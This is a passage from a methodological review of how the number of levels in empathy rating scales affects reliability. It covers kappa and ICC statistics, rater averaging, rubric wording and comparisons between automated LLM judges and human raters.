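| Respondents using the scale roughly as intended | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Boundaries out of order, in the worst group of respondents | 17% | 48% | 63% |
| Correlation with self-esteem | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

A boundary is out of order when people effectively skip a level, so that it is not the most likely answer at any degree of well-being. Skipping became much more common as the scale gained levels, but reliability still rose. This supports the claim that using fine levels poorly reduces reliability less than removing them does.

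The last row shows the opposite trend. People who feel their lives are going well should also tend to have high self-esteem, and four-level scores had the strongest correlation with self-esteem. Correlations with self-efficacy, a person's confidence in coping with difficulties, also fell as levels were added, from 0.41 to 0.33. The shortest scale's correlations may have been higher partly because its format was similar to that of the other questions, which had five levels for self-esteem and four for self-efficacy. Still, a designer who looked only at reliability would choose eleven levels and might get a less useful measure.

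The newest study, *How continuous is continuous enough* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), compares ordinary scales with a continuous line on which people can mark any point. It began with simulated questionnaires. For 200 people answering 11 questions, reliability was 0.81 with three levels, 0.84 with five, 0.85 with seven and 0.86 with a continuous line. For 61 questions, it rose only from 0.97 with three levels to 0.98 with a continuous line. Extra levels therefore improve reliability most when there are few questions.

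Yang and colleagues then had 3,434 Taiwanese pupils rate their interest in six kinds of work, with ten questions on each. Average reliability across the six was 0.72 with five levels, 0.80 with seven, 0.83 with either nine or twenty, and 0.88 with a continuous line. The gains slowed at about 7.6 levels.

The jump from five levels to seven is too large for rounding alone to explain, since the same step added less than 0.01 in the 11-question simulation. One possible cause is practice, because the same 371 pupils used the five-, seven- and nine-level scales in a single session and may have become more consistent as they went along. Yang and colleagues didn't test a three-level scale on pupils, so their experiment doesn't directly compare three levels with five.

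### Measuring how fully people use the levels

Reliability is one way to judge extra levels. Another is to check whether people actually use them. The Shannon index, which comes from information theory, measures how widely scores spread over the available levels:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of scores at level *i*. The index is 0 if everything gets the same score and reaches its maximum when all levels are equally common. That maximum is 1.00 for two levels, 1.58 for three and 2.32 for five. Dividing the index by its maximum gives the evenness, which shows how fully people use the available levels. The interpretation scores on TalkLife have an index of about 0.9, so their three-level scale carried less information than an evenly used two-level scale would have.

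In *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D-5L compared to the EQ-5D-3L*, Janssen, Pickard and colleagues (2012) applied the index to a health questionnaire with questions about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The questionnaire originally had three levels per question, and its developers later made a version with five. In six countries, 3,919 people, most of them with chronic conditions, answered both versions.

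The average Shannon index rose from 1.24 with three levels to 1.87 with five, and evenness rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.81, so people had spread out over the new levels. The ceiling effect, the share of people who reported no problems on any question, fell from 20.2 to 16.0 per cent. *Comparing the EQ-5D 3L and 5L* found a smaller rise in the index, from 0.59 to 0.87, in the general population, where people are healthier and have less use for extra levels of illness.

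The answers about pain show that the middle level had combined degrees of pain that a doctor would want to distinguish. Of the 2,084 people who chose "moderate" on the three-level version, 43 per cent chose "slight" on the five-level version, 42 per cent chose "moderate" and 12 per cent chose "severe".

A higher Shannon index doesn't prove that the extra levels mean anything, because picking from five levels at random would give the maximum score of 2.32. Janssen and colleagues tested whether the levels were meaningful by having most respondents also rate each problem on a line from 0 to 100. For every question, among people who had given the same answer on the three-level version, those who chose a worse level on the five-level version also reported worse problems on the line. This is good evidence that the new levels captured real differences, although the same people supplied all three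 ratings. Researchers who use the index for empathy scores need a similar check.

### When the rater is judging somebody else

People who rate their own pain have direct access to it, but empathy raters judge somebody else's words, and two raters may disagree about what those words convey. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985) seem to address this situation in *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, which simulated pairs of raters scoring 200 cases on scales with 2 to 100 levels. Reliability rose steeply from two levels to three, kept rising up to seven, and then barely changed. When the raters agreed exactly on 60 per cent of cases, reliability was 0.54 with seven levels and 0.59 with a hundred.

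Cicchetti and colleagues' simulation has a serious problem as evidence about human raters, because it fixed exact agreement at 30, 50, 60 or 70 per cent however many levels the scale had. Two people who match on 60 per cent of cases with two levels would match on far fewer with a hundred. The simulated raters therefore became much more skilled as the scale grew.

Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the results. If raters use all *k* levels equally often and choose different levels at random whenever they disagree, both plain kappa and quadratically weighted kappa are:

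κ = 1 − (1 − A) × k / (k − 1)

If exact agreement *A* stays at 0.60, kappa is 0.20 for two levels, 0.40 for three, 0.50 for five, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for a hundred. It rises only because chance agreement falls, from 50 per cent with two levels to 14 per cent with seven and 1 per cent with a hundred. The well-known levelling-off at seven levels therefore comes from the formula, not from how finely people can judge.

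Experiments with real observers are older and less favourable to long scales. Cicchetti and colleagues cite a 1979 study of psychiatric assessments by Remington and others, in which clinicians' ratings were as reliable with three levels (absent, mild to moderate, severe) as with two or with a scale from 0 to 100. Cicchetti and colleagues suspect that this finding is specific to that sample. Preston and Colman report that Symonds (1924) favoured seven levels for reliability between raters, while Bendig (1954) found that reliability was roughly constant from three levels to nine and lower with eleven. Preston and Colman say that their own conclusions need testing on ratings of other people's behaviour.

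Gries, Berry and colleagues (2018) reviewed 186 publications on questionnaires that patients fill in about themselves (*Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*). They conclude that five or six levels are generally more informative than fewer, although one study in the review, of 579 hospital patients in Singapore, found three levels as reliable as five. They excluded instruments on which a clinician or other observer gives the rating, so the review leaves open whether the same is true of observers' ratings.

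Self-report results are hard to apply to empathy raters because people have habits in how they use a scale. Someone who prefers extreme answers will probably give them each time they fill in a questionnaire, which makes their scores look more repeatable. But when two observers rate the same reply, one observer's preference for extremes makes them disagree. Longer scales leave more room for such habits, so reliability figures from questionnaires may overstate what empathy raters would gain from extra levels.

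However, an empathy rating is often a single score from one observer, so rounding errors can't cancel out across many items as they can in most questionnaires. Lehmann and Hulbert recommended at least five or six levels for single scores, and Yang and colleagues' simulations suggest that extra levels should help most in this case.

The gain also depends on how well raters agree. If their impressions of empathy correlate at 0.30 instead of 0.60, moving from three levels to five raises a single score's correlation with true quality from 0.49 to 0.53. Better raters, whose impressions correlate at 0.60, would raise it far more, to 0.70 even with three levels. Five levels are still better in both cases, provided that raters' impressions don't become noisier on a longer scale, which none of these experiments tested for empathy.

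## The argument that definitions and averaging matter more than the number of levels

The first two arguments are about which scale works best given the errors raters make. A third view is that researchers should reduce those errors. On this view, raters confuse a 3 with a 4 because the rubric doesn't clearly define a 4, one score has to cover several different qualities, and researchers usually ask only one rater, once. Fixing these problems would make a scale with five or nine levels usable. Psychotherapy researchers have been trying to fix them for about sixty years, with mixed results.

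### Better definitions

Charles Truax devised the nine-stage *Accurate Empathy Scale* in the 1960s for raters listening to recorded therapy. At Stage 1, the therapist "seems completely unaware of even the most conspicuous of the client's feelings" and may be bored or busy giving advice. At Stage 8, the therapist accurately interprets every feeling the client acknowledges and tentatively uncovers others the client is scarcely aware of. The therapist also notices mistakes and quickly corrects them, and speaks in a tone that reflects the seriousness of the conversation.

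A longer definition can give raters more to disagree about. Stage 8 is defined in detail, but a rater has to judge accuracy, depth, tentativeness, the handling of mistakes and tone of voice, and then give one number for all of them. A therapist who uncovers a hidden feeling but speaks in a flat, overconfident voice doesn't fit the whole definition, and two raters could reasonably disagree about which part matters most.

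Robert Carkhuff's 1969 revision has five levels. Carkhuff described it as a systematic attempt to reduce ambiguity and increase reliability, and meant it to apply to all kinds of relationships. These aims explain why he rewrote the scale, but he does not appear to have recorded why he chose five levels rather than four or seven.

Raters using these scales decide whether the therapist's reply detracts from what the client said, is interchangeable with it or adds to it, according to *Observer Ratings*, a short guide to such measures. *Carkhuff and Truax Empathy Scales* reproduces a version that Dustin MacDonald adapted for volunteers who take calls from people in distress. In shortened form, its levels are these:

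| Level | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Shows little or no awareness of the caller's feelings, perhaps by changing the subject or giving advice |
| 2 | Responds to the surface message but omits or misreads the feeling, such as "angry" for "hurt" |
| 3 | Matches what the caller has obviously expressed |
| 4 | Adds something by identifying a feeling the caller has only implied |
| 5 | Responds to the full range of surface and underlying feelings, perhaps linking them to earlier ones |

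With these definitions, telling a 3 from a 4 is fairly easy. Suppose a caller says, "I'm so angry that my sister didn't invite me to her wedding." The reply "You're angry that she left you out" is a 3 because it restates what the caller said. "It sounds as if it hurt, too" is a 4 because the caller never mentioned being hurt. Telling a 4 from a 5 is much harder, because a rater has to decide how much of the caller's underlying feeling a reply must capture to count as a 5. So which boundary is hard to judge depends on how the designer words the levels.

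In the five-point scale by Moyers and colleagues, the boundary between 3 and 4 is vaguer, since a rater has to tell "modest success" from accurate understanding. Under the manual, coders also start from a default score of 3 and move up or down, and a 3 may reflect mixed practice. These instructions build in a tendency to score near the middle, because a 3 can mean modest success, a mixture of good and bad, or that the coder heard no reason to move from the default.

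The review *From Persuasion to Partnership* calls their coding system, the MITI, the most widely used standard for motivational interviewing. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a trial that used version 4.2.1, says the MITI has good psychometric properties. But studies using its global scores, which each describe a whole session with one number, have often found weaker reliability.

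In *Rate My Therapist*, trained raters scored 200 drug and alcohol counselling sessions on a seven-point empathy scale from version 3.0, with an ICC of 0.60. (*Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services* describes version 3.0 as having five points, but the better sessions in *Rate My Therapist* averaged 5.90, so its raters must have used a longer scale.) When the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, kappa was 0.74. The higher figure is weak evidence for short scales, because kappa and the ICC are different statistics and because few sessions can have been close to the dividing line, given that the two groups averaged 5.90 and 2.16.

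Reliability was lower in a weight-loss trial. *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports an ICC of 0.53 for the average of two raters' empathy scores, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.80, which is wide enough to include both no reliability and good reliability. Both raters averaged 3.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6, so the consultations differed little and a high ICC was unlikely. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* describes a trial whose researchers left all five global scores out of their analysis because reliability was low. They instead used counts of behaviours such as open questions, which raters usually find easier to agree on.

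Raters given hardly any instructions can be about as reliable. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, two university students used a 1-to-9 scale to rate how empathetic therapists seemed in short session segments. The researchers summarized empathy in a single phrase and told the students to rely on their first impressions. The ICC for the average of the two students' ratings was 0.58, slightly above the CAMWEL figure. The recordings were too different for a fair comparison, but these results give little reason to think that defining every level guarantees reliable scores.

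### More raters

The case for averaging is much stronger. Suppose half of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between replies and half is error, so reliability is 0.50. If four raters score every reply and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores leaves the real variation unchanged and cuts the error variation to a quarter. Reliability rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.125), or 0.80.

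The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater, *k* is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

The formula works well on real empathy ratings. In *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian had four raters use Carkhuff's scale to score 64 counsellors, most of them students. The ICC for pairs of raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.50 and averaged 0.32, which is poor. For all four raters together it was 0.65, exactly what the formula predicts from 0.32. Researchers sometimes report only the ICC for all the raters together, which can make a scale seem far more reliable than it would be with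 one rater.

Adding a second rater also improves reliability more than adding levels does. In the earlier calculation, where two raters' impressions correlate at 0.60, one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.50 with three levels, 0.56 with five, and at most 0.60 however many levels there are. Averaging two raters' scores on three levels gives 0.67. Averaging four raters' scores gives 0.80 with three levels and about 0.83 with five.

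Averaging also supplies some of the levels that a three-point scale lacks. Four raters who each choose 1, 2 or 3 can produce nine different averages, as many as Truax had stages. This slightly weakens the third view, which holds that averaging makes finer scales usable, because averaging also makes them less necessary. Going from three levels to five adds 0.06 to the reliability of one rater's scores but only about 0.03 to the reliability of four raters' average.

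### What averaging can't remove

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If every rater scores half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high, however many raters there are.

Two of Rennie and colleagues' four raters belonged to a human services organisation in Guelph, and two were graduate students at York University in Toronto. The Guelph raters gave the recordings an average score of 1.67, while the York raters gave the same recordings 2.35. The Guelph group had trained with a modified version of Carkhuff's scale, which may explain the gap. Adding more raters from Guelph would presumably have produced a more precise estimate of the Guelph standard, without showing whether that standard was right.

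A shared bias that affects some counsellors more than others is worse than a difference in strictness, because it also distorts the counsellors' ranking. If all raters are impressed by a warm voice, they will agree that the counsellor with the warmest voice is the most empathic. This counts in the ICC as a real difference between counsellors, and averaging the ratings makes it stand out more.

Automated judges pose a similar problem because repeated scores from one model are likely to share its biases. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software for running such judges and test it on 80 chatbot conversations with reference scores. Combining three or five judgements from the same model raised the share of exact matches by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. A panel of three different models matched the reference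 scores less often than Gemini alone (57.1 against 60.4 per cent) because one of the three was very poor. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each set-up only once, so the small differences may be chance.

### Dividing empathy into parts

The remaining fix is to rate several aspects of empathy separately instead of giving one overall rating. *Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale* (Decker, Nich and colleagues, 2013) divides a therapist's empathy into nine items that cover its affective, cognitive and attitudinal sides and the therapist's attunement to the client. One item covers the therapist's voice, including whether the therapist varies its pitch to suit the client's mood. Each item has seven levels, from "not at all" to "extremely", according to *Formality in psychotherapy*, a later study that used the scale. The item scores add up to a total between 9 and 63.

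Raters scored 315 sessions by 91 therapists, and the ICC was between 0.87 and 0.91. That is very high for empathy, so having seven levels per item evidently didn't prevent high reliability. It is unclear from the abstract whether the ICC is for one rater or an average of several. If it is for an average of two, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.77 to 0.83 for one rater. If it is for an average of four, the formula gives 0.63 to 0.72, which is still about twice what Rennie and colleagues found for single raters.

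It is less clear that dividing empathy into nine parts was the reason. Decker and colleagues report that the items' internal consistency, a measure of how closely they vary together, was 0.94. Applying the same formula in reverse, with items in place of raters, gives an average correlation between items of about 0.64, so a therapist who scored well on one item usually scored well on the rest. These qualities may occur together, or raters may have formed one overall impression and recorded it nine times. Decker and colleagues found some support for treating the items as measures of a single quality.

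If the items do measure a single quality, one good question might be enough. *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* uses a single item intended to cover six components of empathy.

### Adding up yes-or-no checks

Yes-or-no checks, which hamel.dev recommends in place of one long scale, divide the judgement as far as it will go. Rao and Callison-Burch's software puts each check to the judge separately, so that the answer to one does not influence the next, and then adds up the weighted answers. For a rubric with at least one desirable feature, the score is:

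score = Σ wᵢ vᵢ / W

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer to check *i* is yes and 0 if it is no, and wᵢ is the weight of that check. W is the sum of the positive weights. Checks for faults have negative weights, and the software sets any negative score to 0.

Suppose a designer uses four checks for replies to the forum post about an anxiety attack. Naming the person's feeling adds 2 points, mentioning something specific about their situation adds 2, asking a specific question adds 1 and playing down the problem subtracts 2, so W is 5.

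| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "This must be terrifying." | 2 / 5 | 0.4 |
| "This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" | (2 + 1) / 5 | 0.6 |
| "This must be terrifying, but everyone gets anxious." | (2 − 2) / 5 | 0 |

Four coarse judgements produce six possible scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), and raters never have to decide whether a reply deserves 0.4 or 0.6. But the rubric's designer chose to count naming a feeling twice as much as asking a question, and other designers would choose other weights. The method moves part of the disagreement from raters to designers, where agreement statistics can't detect it.

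Rao and Callison-Burch tried the method on a benchmark for AI systems that research a topic and write up the results. The benchmark has 65 questions and 931 checks, about 14 per question. Two automated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same answer on 78.5 per cent of the checks, with a kappa of only 0.53, but both judges' totals ranked the three systems in the same order.

Their totals were not interchangeable, though. Claude gave OpenAI's system 0.62 and Gemini gave it 0.77, so adding up the checks does not remove differences in how generous judges are. The judges also disagreed on 28 per cent of the checks about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15 per cent of the checks about listing things and depth. They would probably disagree fairly often on checks such as "Does the reply play down the problem?" too.

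Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested both better instructions and smaller questions. They compared scores from two automated judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with existing human scores for student essays and for language models' attempts to follow instructions. They edited only the automated judges' rubrics, so the study can't show whether the changes would have helped human raters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put every pair of texts in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

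Better instructions mostly improved agreement with people. The edited essay rubrics added context and three sample essays (good, middling and poor), and the judge scored each quality separately. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.44 when it scored all the qualities at once to 0.55 with the edited rubric. Llama benefited less consistently. Its agreement on word choice in the same essays fell from 0.55 when it scored each quality separately to 0.51 when the rubric also included the context and samples.

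Dividing the judgement into yes-or-no questions worked less well. Experts had given 250 attempts to follow instructions an overall score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no for each requirement. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.54 on the overall scores, 0.46 on the yes-or-no answers when it received the questions separately, and only 0.17 when it received them all together. The judges leaned heavily towards yes when they received the questions together.

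Huynh and colleagues suspect that counting every requirement equally is part of the problem. The experts' overall scores agreed with the sums of their scores for each part at only 0.53, so even for people, adding up the parts was not the same as judging the whole. Among the essay rubrics, splitting the judgement into parts helped slightly when the overall score involved many complicated decisions, and mostly did not help when it was simpler. Empathy as Truax defined it seems closer to the complicated kind, but Huynh and colleagues did not test it.

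### Ratings with the client's words erased

All these changes aim to make raters more consistent, but consistent raters may still be responding to the wrong thing. Truax's own research raised this possibility in 1966. Four raters scored 50 therapy segments on the *Accurate Empathy Scale*, and scored the same segments after Truax had erased everything the client said. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68.

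Without the client's words, a rater can't directly check whether the therapist understood them. "You sound terrified" is accurate if the client is frightened and badly wrong if the client is furious. If raters were mainly judging accuracy, removing the client's words should have made a large difference, but it made almost none. Unreliable scores can't correlate perfectly, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings has to be judged against a lower maximum. The reliabilities were 0.76 for the full segments and 0.66 for the edited ones, so the highest correlation to expect was √(0.76 × 0.66), or 0.71.

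Rennie and colleagues point out weaknesses in Truax's test. All the segments came from five therapists, so raters could have recognised a voice and remembered whether that therapist was any good. Rennie and colleagues therefore repeated the test with their 64 counsellors. Raters returned their scores for the full recordings before receiving the edited ones, which were in a different order. For half of the counsellors, the edited recording also came from a different part of the interview.

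| Test | Correlation between ratings with and without the client |
|---|---|
| Truax, same segments | 0.68 |
| Rennie and colleagues, same segments | 0.61 |
| Rennie and colleagues, different segments | 0.51 |

For the same segments, with reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.69, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.67, so 0.61 is again close to the maximum. These maximums are approximate because the same raters scored both versions. A rater who likes certain voices would favour them both times, which raises the correlation without raising agreement with other raters.

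Rennie and colleagues then looked for what the raters were responding to. Counsellors scored higher on empathy if they invited the client to talk, for example with open questions, and if they had energetic, caring voices. They scored lower if they asked closed questions, offered interpretations and advice, or had thin, low-energy voices. Six such features of speech explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the average scores, whether or not the raters could hear the client.

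Some of this is legitimate, because raters are instructed to consider tone of voice, which is part of Truax's Stage 8 and has its own item on the Therapist Empathy Scale. A counsellor's replies also contain clues to what the client said, and counsellors who understand their clients may well ask more open questions, so the correlations don't prove that raters ignored the client. A stricter test would pair each counsellor's replies with a different client's words, which would keep the style but remove the accuracy. If the scores hardly fell, the raters could not have been measuring accurate empathy.

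Clearer definitions could make this problem worse, because raters can often spot a named feeling or a specific question without reading what the other person wrote. A hurried rater could give "This must be terrifying" the top level for interpretations in EPITOME without looking at the post it answers.

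## Why agreement figures from short and long scales cannot be compared directly

People who favour short scales report that raters agree more when there are fewer levels, but people who favour long scales report that reliability falls. Both can be right about the same raters and replies because they usually use different statistics. Exact agreement and unweighted kappa tend to rise as a scale loses levels, while quadratically weighted kappa and the ICC tend to fall.

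### One set of ratings on three scales

Suppose two raters score 100 replies from 1 to 5, and each uses every level 20 times. Rows show the first rater's scores and columns show the second's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The raters agree on 52 replies and are one level apart on the other 48. Each pair of neighbouring levels accounts for 12 of those disagreements.

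Merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves three levels and removes the disagreements within each pair, so the raters match on 76 replies. Also merging 3 into the bottom level leaves two levels (1–3 and 4–5) and raises the matches to 88. The 12 remaining disagreements are all between a 3 and a 4.

Chance agreement also rises. Because both raters use the levels equally often, it is the sum of the squared shares of each level.

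| | Chance agreement | Plain kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 | (0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Three levels | 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36 | (0.76 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.63 |
| Two levels | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 | (0.88 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.75 |

Quadratically weighted kappa is also easy to calculate here. Raters never disagree by more than one level on any of the three scales, so the observed squared distance equals the share of replies on which they disagree.

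| | Observed squared distance | Expected by chance | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | 0.48 | 4.00 | 1 − 0.48 / 4.00 = 0.88 |
| Three levels | 0.24 | 1.60 | 1 − 0.24 / 1.60 = 0.85 |
| Two levels | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 − 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.75 |

When a scale goes from five levels to three, the observed distance between raters' scores halves, but the distance expected by chance falls by 60 per cent, so kappa falls. A one-level disagreement is minor on a five-level scale but the largest possible on a two-level scale, which is why plain and weighted kappa are identical with two levels.

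The three statistics measure different things. Exact agreement is how often a second rater would give the same score. Plain kappa puts exact agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Quadratically weighted kappa measures how small the raters' disagreements are compared with the spread of scores, and in this example it equals the ordinary correlation between the two raters' scores. The raters are equally good at judging empathy in every row of each table.

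### How the choice of weights matters

*Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) shows that quadratically weighted kappa should increase with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions. The ICC that Cicchetti and colleagues used to argue for seven levels is equivalent to quadratically weighted kappa.

Brenner and Kliebsch found that linearly weighted kappa is less sensitive to scale length than quadratically weighted kappa. Linear weighting counts a two-level disagreement as twice as serious as a one-level disagreement, rather than four times. In the worked example, linearly weighted kappa is 0.70 with five levels and 0.75 with three or two. It changes little because it is a weighted average of the kappas from splitting the scale in two at each boundary between levels. Splitting the five levels at the outer boundaries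 gives 0.63 and splitting them at the inner ones gives 0.75, so removing the outer boundaries raises the average only slightly.

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proves that on a scale with an odd number of levels, the statistic does not depend on how often raters agree on the middle level if at least one rater uses the levels symmetrically. On a five-point scale, that means giving as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s, as both raters do in the worked example. If they also agreed on a 3 for another 100 replies, exact agreement would rise from 52 to 76 per cent and plain kappa from 0.40 to 0.60, but quadratically weighted kappa would stay at 0.88. Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single figure.

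### Why merging usually raises plain kappa

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that in practically any table with three or more levels, merging some pair of levels raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. Merging two levels raises kappa if raters confuse them more, relative to chance, than they confuse levels in general. In the worked example, one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2 on 12 replies, compared with 8 expected by chance. They disagree on 48 replies overall, compared with 80 expected by chance, so merging 1 and 2 raises kappa. Merging 1 and 5, which the raters never confuse, would lower it to 0.33.

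Designers shorten an empathy scale by merging neighbouring levels. Raters usually confuse these levels most, so kappa will probably rise whether or not the shorter scale is any better. Warrens illustrates this with a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and their sons. Merging its five categories step by step into two raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.41, although the underlying data are the same. Warrens cautions against merging levels on statistical grounds alone, though a rise in kappa can help identify levels that are easily confused.

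Real ratings show much the same pattern as the invented ones. In *Cohen's Kappa*, Bland gives data on 366 people whose physical health a general practitioner and a health visitor (a community nurse) each rated as poor, fair, good or excellent. Merging the four levels into two raises exact agreement from 44 to 71 per cent and plain kappa from 0.13 to 0.31, but lowers quadratically weighted kappa from 0.35 to 0.31. Which scale appears to give better agreement therefore depends on the statistic used.

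### Merging scores is not the same as using a shorter scale

All these calculations merge scores that raters have already given. Raters who see only two levels from the start may judge differently. When the worked example merges 3 into the bottom level, every 3 becomes a fail, but a rater choosing between pass and fail might pass some of those replies. If each rater tossed a coin for every reply they would have given a 3, they would match on about 84 replies instead of 88, and kappa would be 0.68 instead of 0.75. A shorter scale could also produce better agreement than merging if its levels were easier to recognise.

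In *Collapsing Scale Categories*, Colvin and Gorgun (2020) randomly assigned 991 people to answer a self-esteem questionnaire with four, six or eight levels, then merged the longer versions down to four. Most properties of the three resulting scales were similar. But the version that had four levels from the start correlated most strongly with another measure of self-esteem, so merging didn't fully reproduce the shorter scale. Participants rated themselves and only the end levels had labels, so the result may not apply to observers using a detailed rubric.

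Whether merging levels distorts the data also depends on how people choose a level. In the graded response model, a standard statistical model, each boundary separates all the levels below it from all the levels above it, so removing one boundary leaves the others intact. In the generalized partial credit model, another standard one, people in effect choose between neighbouring levels. Quan and Wang, in *Collapsing or Not?*, show mathematically that merging is compatible with the first model but makes the data fit the second badly. Researchers rarely know which model describes their raters better, so merging can't replace an experiment in which raters use both scales.

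### A real three-level scale

Near misses also occur on short scales. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness, from 0 to 2. They also scored 39 of the answers for groundedness, meaning whether the chatbot's source documents supported them.

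| | Correctness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters gave the same score | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal version | 0.687 | 0.894 |
| Linearly weighted kappa, average of pairs | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.519 | 0.848 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance with any number of raters but treats the levels as unordered, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 0 and 2. The ordinal version of alpha penalizes disagreements between adjacent levels less. Farinas and colleagues explain that the two figures for correctness differ because raters often split between 1 and 2.

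Raters can evidently have trouble telling a 1 from a 2 on a three-level scale, just as they can with a 3 and a 4 on a longer one. The same raters agreed much more on groundedness, also rated on three levels, so agreement depended heavily on what they were judging.

Agreement also depended on the answers being scored. When the team scored answers from another version of the chatbot's language model, alpha for groundedness was only 0.661. If agreement can change that much with the same rubric and questions, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two studies with different scales is very weak evidence of how the number of levels affects agreement.

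### Comparing judges with people who disagree

A separate problem arises when researchers test whether an automated judge is as good as a human rater. They often combine several people's scores into one, such as the median, then compare how well the judge agrees with that score to how well the people agree with one another. This comparison can make the judge seem better than people on the items people find hardest.

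*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this advantage can come from the comparison itself. The researchers reanalysed human ratings of computer code and of short texts about code, all on five-level scales, and measured agreement with ordinal alpha. In one collection, six people had rated how well 400 notes on software changes explained the reason for the change. On the 200 notes where their scores differed by two levels or more, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40, while GPT-4's agreement with their median score was 0.63.

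But a median is a steadier target than one person's score. He and colleagues therefore compared each person's scores with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all 400 notes, GPT-4's agreement was slightly lower than the human figure, at 0.75 against 0.78.

The other cause is how the replies were selected. If researchers choose replies because two raters disagreed about them, those raters will agree poorly on those replies. A third rater, whose ratings weren't used in the selection, will often give a score between theirs. Suppose two raters give a reply a 2 and a 4. Their median is 3, so anyone who gives a 3 matches it and seems more accurate than either rater, even if the 3 was a lazy guess.

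He and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo with people on summaries of code, each rated by three people. GPT-4-turbo had a large lead on the disputed summaries, even when compared with a held-out person. To see whether a human would lead too, they put one of the three raters in the judge's place and called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed about it. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. An apparently superhuman score on disputed items is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgement, since an ordinary person gets one too.

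Selecting only items on which everyone agrees has the opposite effect. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 by definition, so any judge will look worse. When He and colleagues used five raters to pick the undisputed notes and tested the sixth, human agreement on the reason for the change was 0.76, and GPT-4's was still significantly lower.

The same problems would affect studies of empathy, and scale length adds another. In the worked example, the two raters disagree about 48 replies on a five-level scale, 24 on a three-level scale and 12 on a two-level scale. A judge scored on "disputed replies" is therefore scored on a different set of replies for each scale, even when the underlying ratings are identical.

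### What a study should report

According to *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* (2016), reporting guidelines recommend statistics of the kappa family for ordered levels but don't say which weights to use. Bland suspects that people accept their software's default weights, and advises researchers to choose the weights before seeing the data and to report which ones they used.

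The most useful thing to publish is the full table of both raters' scores, like the five-by-five table above. Readers can calculate any agreement statistic from it, or merge its levels to compare it roughly with a study that used a shorter scale. With more than two raters, the equivalent is each rater's score for every reply, which He and colleagues also recommend releasing.

A study should also give one weighted and one unweighted statistic in the text. In the worked example, the raters gave different scores to nearly half the replies but were never more than one level apart. A reader who saw only the weighted kappa of 0.88 would miss how often the raters disagreed, and one who saw only the unweighted kappa of 0.40 would miss how small the disagreements were.

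Finally, readers need to know how often each rater used each level, because kappa depends on it even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each classify 90 per cent of replies correctly as empathic or not, with independent errors. They agree on 82 per cent of replies however common empathy is. But a formula in Bland's slides gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the replies are empathic and 0.25 if one in twenty is.

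## Whether human raters can tell neighbouring levels of empathy apart

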